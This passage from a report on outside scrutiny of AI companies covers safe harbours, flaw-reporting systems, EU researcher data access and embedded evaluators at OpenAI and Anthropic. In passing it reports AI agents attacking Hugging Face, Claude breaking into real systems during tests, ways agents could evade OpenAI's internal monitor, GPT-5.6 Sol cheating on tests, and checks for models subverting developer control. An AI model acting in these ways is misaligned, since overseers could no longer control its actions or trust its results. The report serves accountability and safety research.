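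| Meta | Safe harbour for security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | Nothing wider by February 2025 |
| Inflection and Midjourney | No safe harbour | Nothing wider by February 2025 |

The additions mostly concern attacks and catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's bounty rewards a certain kind of jailbreak, and a finding that Claude could deepen a user's delusions would not qualify. Other companies have set similar limits. IBM's (2025) safe-harbour policy protects "Good Faith Security Research", which it defines as work on security flaws and vulnerabilities.

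In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reporting schemes for other firms, released a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith tests as authorised, take no legal action, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The standard could spread quickly because companies can adopt its wording as it is. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer but didn't announce which customers had adopted it.

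The wording also leaves a gap for products built on another company's model, because it covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a hospital's chatbot runs on OpenAI's model, the hospital's promise doesn't bind OpenAI. Testers would need to check both organisations' policies, and should save dated copies because either can change its terms.

### Could a safe harbour protect bad actors?

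Someone who wants instructions for making a poison could claim to be a researcher to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it, and a court could examine the evidence afterwards.

This works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. A company may have only minutes to decide whether to keep serving a user who is asking about nerve agents, and a later review can't take back an answer. Registering researchers in advance would help the company decide. The company could also leave its filters on, since promising not to close an account doesn't require it to provide the answers. Researchers could still test the product as the public uses it, which is usually what matters for harmful advice. To find out what the model can do without its filters, they would need deeper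 access and the security measures that go with it.

The paper calls for more evidence on the balance between better research and misuse. One useful figure would be the share of suspended accounts that companies later restored because the user was a genuine researcher.

### Reporting a fault that affects several companies

Suppose a tester discovers a phrase that makes chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stop offering crisis advice. Telling only one company would leave the other two chatbots vulnerable, while publishing the phrase immediately would let anyone use it. Models from different companies often share faults like this because the companies build them by similar methods.

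*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposed a system for handling such faults. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe its three main parts:

- A standard report would identify the system, the time of the test, the policy that the behaviour violates, and the steps to reproduce it. For a bad reply, it should also say how often the reply appears when people ask relevant questions.
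- Each company would publish rules of engagement for testers, with a safe harbour for those who follow them. Its reporting scheme would accept safety problems as well as security flaws, and let people report anonymously.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who needed it, including developers, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive faults it would decide how long to wait before telling the public.

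The request for a frequency is especially useful because a company could tell one striking screenshot from 45 failures in 300 trials, and would know what result to look for after a fix.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long handled software vulnerabilities that affect several suppliers. Reporting of problems with AI is much less organised. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

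The tester in the example would have to fill in 17 or 18 required fields on the three companies' vulnerability forms, and 13 more to tell CERT. Even then, the companies might reject the report because a failure to give crisis advice isn't a security vulnerability.

FLARE-AI is the same team's attempt at a common reporting form. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because possessing such material can be a crime, the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Everyone else fills in six required fields and can then choose who receives the report. The system doesn't store reports centrally, so there is no single collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

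The form is available, but most of the system for delivering reports is not. As of July 2026, only a few organisations were receiving reports through it, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The tool is for voluntary coordination and is separate from the incident reports that some laws require of companies.

Easier reporting could overwhelm the people who have to read the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided to end their bug bounty. According to pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), they had received too many worthless AI-generated reports, some describing functions that didn't exist. Genuine reports can pile up too. In June 2026 Anthropic said that "verifying, disclosing, and patching" flaws had become the bottleneck in cybersecurity, according to the security research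 newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

A standard form should help staff deal with junk reports, because they can quickly set aside any that lack steps to reproduce the fault. HackerOne penalises people who submit fabricated findings and permanently bans them for a third offence. A safe harbour needn't include payment, so a company can protect testers without giving anyone a financial reason to send junk.

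But a system that sends one report to a dozen organisations can also waste time at each of them. A coordination centre could prevent this by checking reports before passing them on, if it had funding for staff. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI speeds up or slows down recipients' work.

### Access by permission and access by right

A safe harbour protects a test but gives the tester no new information. Some companies also run researcher-access programmes, which may include free credits or deeper access to a model. The company usually chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers strongly suspected that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and say that people without connections might never get a reply.

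A company can also suspend outside access. In September 2026 *Policy Pulse* reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing. The pause may have been prudent after Claude broke into real systems during tests, but researchers who depended on that access had no right to keep it.

An independent body could choose the researchers instead. The University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data, and the 2024 proposal suggested a similar role for universities and the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers. This would reduce favouritism, though a company could still choose its intermediaries.

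The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must either help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, which include serious harm to physical or mental wellbeing, or assess what the company is doing about them. They must also make their results available free of charge. An advice charity probably wouldn't qualify by itself, but it could work with a university.

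Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, or to their own national regulator, which makes a first assessment and passes the application on. If the regulator in the company's base country approves the project, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must suggest an alternative, and the same regulator decides on the request.

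The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They give examples of data that researchers may request, including users' engagement histories, content moderation records and the results of experiments with new features. Such experiments provide the random assignment that a statistician would most want.

A separate part of Article 40 covers data that are already public and requires no approval from a regulator. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. X's terms of service had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves. The fine shows that the Commission is willing to enforce the act, but not how well the newer procedure for private data works.

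The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot to be covered. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The duties haven't started yet. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives January 2027.

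| | Company access programme | Safe harbour | Article 40 access to private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The company sets the rules; ideally an independent reviewer or court settles disputes | A national regulator |
| What researchers gain | Credits, and sometimes deeper access | Protection from lawsuits and suspensions | Data the company holds |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | Yes, by not making the promise | It can object on limited grounds |
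| Use for ChatGPT in early December 2026 | Available to selected applicants | Partial | Not yet |

Once the duties begin, a university team could ask for the data behind OpenAI's claim that it had reduced bad replies about self-harm. The team might request monthly totals for each model version and a sample of conversations to grade in a secure facility. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would probably decide whether to grant the request.

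Nobody knows how such a request would fare. Lawmakers wrote the rules for search engines and social networks, where much of the content is public, but conversations with ChatGPT are private and may include medical histories. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

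The size threshold also does not depend on how risky a product is for each user. If Character.AI has fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, a researcher who wants its records of conversations with teenagers will still have to ask the company.

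## Evaluators inside AI companies and control over what they publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company under an agreement with it. The company shows the evaluator models and records that the public can't see, and usually keeps some control over what the evaluator publishes. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". By December, OpenAI was in a public dispute with one of its evaluators over how much access it had given.

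Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. The risk also depends on how a company runs its models, including whether it monitors every internal use, and evaluators can't learn that by querying a model.

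Two researchers, from the nonprofit METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks as insiders at OpenAI testing the system it used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI also did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward). It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

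### The terms of one agreement

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that starts in early December 2026. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

OpenAI chose Transluce, and each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

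The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

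OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the unredacted report.

The public will learn nothing from the pilot about models that OpenAI uses only internally, because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing those results. This is a serious gap, since risks that arise before release are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators.

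### How an audit differs

An auditor compares a company's conduct with an existing standard. The bias auditors in New York, for example, had to calculate a ratio the city had specified. An embedded evaluator often starts with an open question and works out along the way what evidence would answer it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the field isn't ready for much auditing because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate the way scientists do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design closer to an audit, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

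One claim that Apollo is to assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted "subversion", meaning secretly working against their developers' control, during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim, but confirming the claim is much harder because the evaluators would need all the relevant records and a reliable way to recognise an attempt.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit supports. Auditors examine a system for a limited time at AAL-1, while at AAL-4 they check it continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

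The 2026 pilots are in the lower half of this scale because they are short and the company selects much of the evidence. If OpenAI gives an evaluator 10,000 transcripts, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the company left out the 50 worst. Drawing the sample directly from OpenAI's storage would reduce this problem.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

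According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

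Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. A description of access as "employee-like" should therefore list what the access includes, especially since few employees of a large company can see everything.

METR was able to disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

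The terms can differ even between reports by the same evaluator on the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Sixteen days later METR published its two other reports, from which Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

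### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. At the end of the month, Apollo warned in its own principles that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

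OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November. The table compares their agreements to METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Size and length | Subject | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A report with redactions, which METR may disclose |
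| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of internal alignment tests | One report, on released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
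| Goodfire at OpenAI | An ongoing collaboration | Monitoring and debugging a training run by studying the model's internals | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

If all six of Apollo's staff work full-time, the pilot will take 24 person-months, about four times as many as METR's work at Anthropic. Apollo's subject is broader, so the pilot may need the extra time.

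In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, which gives it more freedom to look for faults OpenAI hadn't thought of.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from raising concerns.

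OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. These points are fair for a first pilot but don't show that the original promise was kept. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In November, Apollo Research said in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its team would look at training, evaluations and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting the project to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

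OpenAI's November announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support. It listed four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Records from one part of one model's training could help assess the first claim but would provide little evidence about the third. The announcement also promised access to other material, including unreleased models, monitoring systems and behaviours those systems had flagged.

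But OpenAI described this as access to "selected" material for the first of two stages. The two sides may have understood that stage differently, and the public statements don't show which reading the agreement supports. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo still plans to publish its reports, though researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive result.

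### Redactions and the right to disclose them

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the conflict over publication. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

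That concern is reasonable, particularly in a report about what makes AI research faster. A detailed account would reveal to competitors which methods worked. It could also speed up the race that many safety researchers want to slow.

The redactions prevent readers from judging the evidence for themselves. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. A second opinion would be most useful for this kind of evidence, but other researchers can't give one without seeing the material.

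METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of its pilot.

These rights improve on some earlier contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing their research. One excerpt also listed the agreement's terms as confidential, so a tester bound by it would have needed permission even to tell readers about the restrictions.

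By June 2026, evaluators could be more open about limits on what they could publish. In a report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Readers who are told about a redaction know to be cautious, but not whether the missing evidence would make the company look better or worse. The rules on conversations with staff create a similar problem. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't establish it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the monitor. The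 rule protects OpenAI against the real risk of mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish awkward facts that nobody wrote down.

### What a report needs to contain

If a report says only that six experts spent four months inside a company and were satisfied, readers have no evidence to check and must trust the experts. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge it for themselves and need only trust that the evaluators are honest. This would also make weak evaluators easier to spot, and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that there are limits to what evaluators can publish. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

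The GPT-5.6 Sol report shows how much a result can depend on one judgement, in this case how to score cheating. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", meaning the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only one, readers could not have seen how widely the estimates varied.

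Reports of negative findings should also include numbers. Suppose an evaluator searches 50,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempt at subversion. If the search catches every attempt, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 17,000. If it catches only half of them, that limit doubles to about 1 in 8,300. Readers can't work out the limit unless the evaluator reports both the number of transcripts and the share of attempts that the search misses. Companies could usually let evaluators publish these numbers without revealing how they train their models.

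Readers also need to know which model versions the evaluators tested, who chose the sample, what access the company refused, who paid, and which conclusions depend on redacted evidence. Evaluators don't yet report these things uniformly. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, is meant to make reports easier to compare. Transluce plans to use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe its working conditions.

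### Auditors and testers with public backing

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds political pressure, but its commitments are voluntary too. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they have them.

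OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of meeting the Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. Anthropic's summary of the pledge refers to "auditors or evaluators", which would cover both an audit against a standard and an open-ended investigation, so readers can't tell from that phrase which one each company has arranged.

A law can make outside scrutiny harder to avoid, as Illinois has tried to do with its audit law, SB 315. But requiring an audit doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. Large companies must have their accounts audited, for example, yet they normally choose and pay the auditor. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint its own experts to evaluate it.

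The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body, but companies have been able to withhold models from it. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given the institute their models before release, although they had backed such testing at a summit five months earlier. Its access has since improved, at least at Anthropic, where it tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. But while access is voluntary, the institute can't be sure of getting the next model, and a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result.

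### Few insiders or many outsiders

Embedded evaluators can find faults that the public can't, as the test of OpenAI's monitoring showed. But there are few of them, and the company decides whether to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't yet settled, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while writing its first report. Apollo Research sensibly excludes staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation, but that doesn't remove the pressure to keep the company's goodwill. METR's disagreement with Anthropic and Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI suggest that evaluators can resist that pressure.

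Outsiders with ordinary access see much less, but anyone can challenge their results. For example, other researchers could test the Mount Sinai team's findings on ChatGPT Health because the team had published its cases. Nobody outside can do the same with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the test scores. Much of the other evidence is confidential.

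Outsiders can still check some of what insiders find. Transluce is allowed to publish only on released models, so other researchers should be able to test the same models for any behaviour that it says OpenAI's tests missed. They will need Transluce's prompts and will have to run them before OpenAI retires the models.
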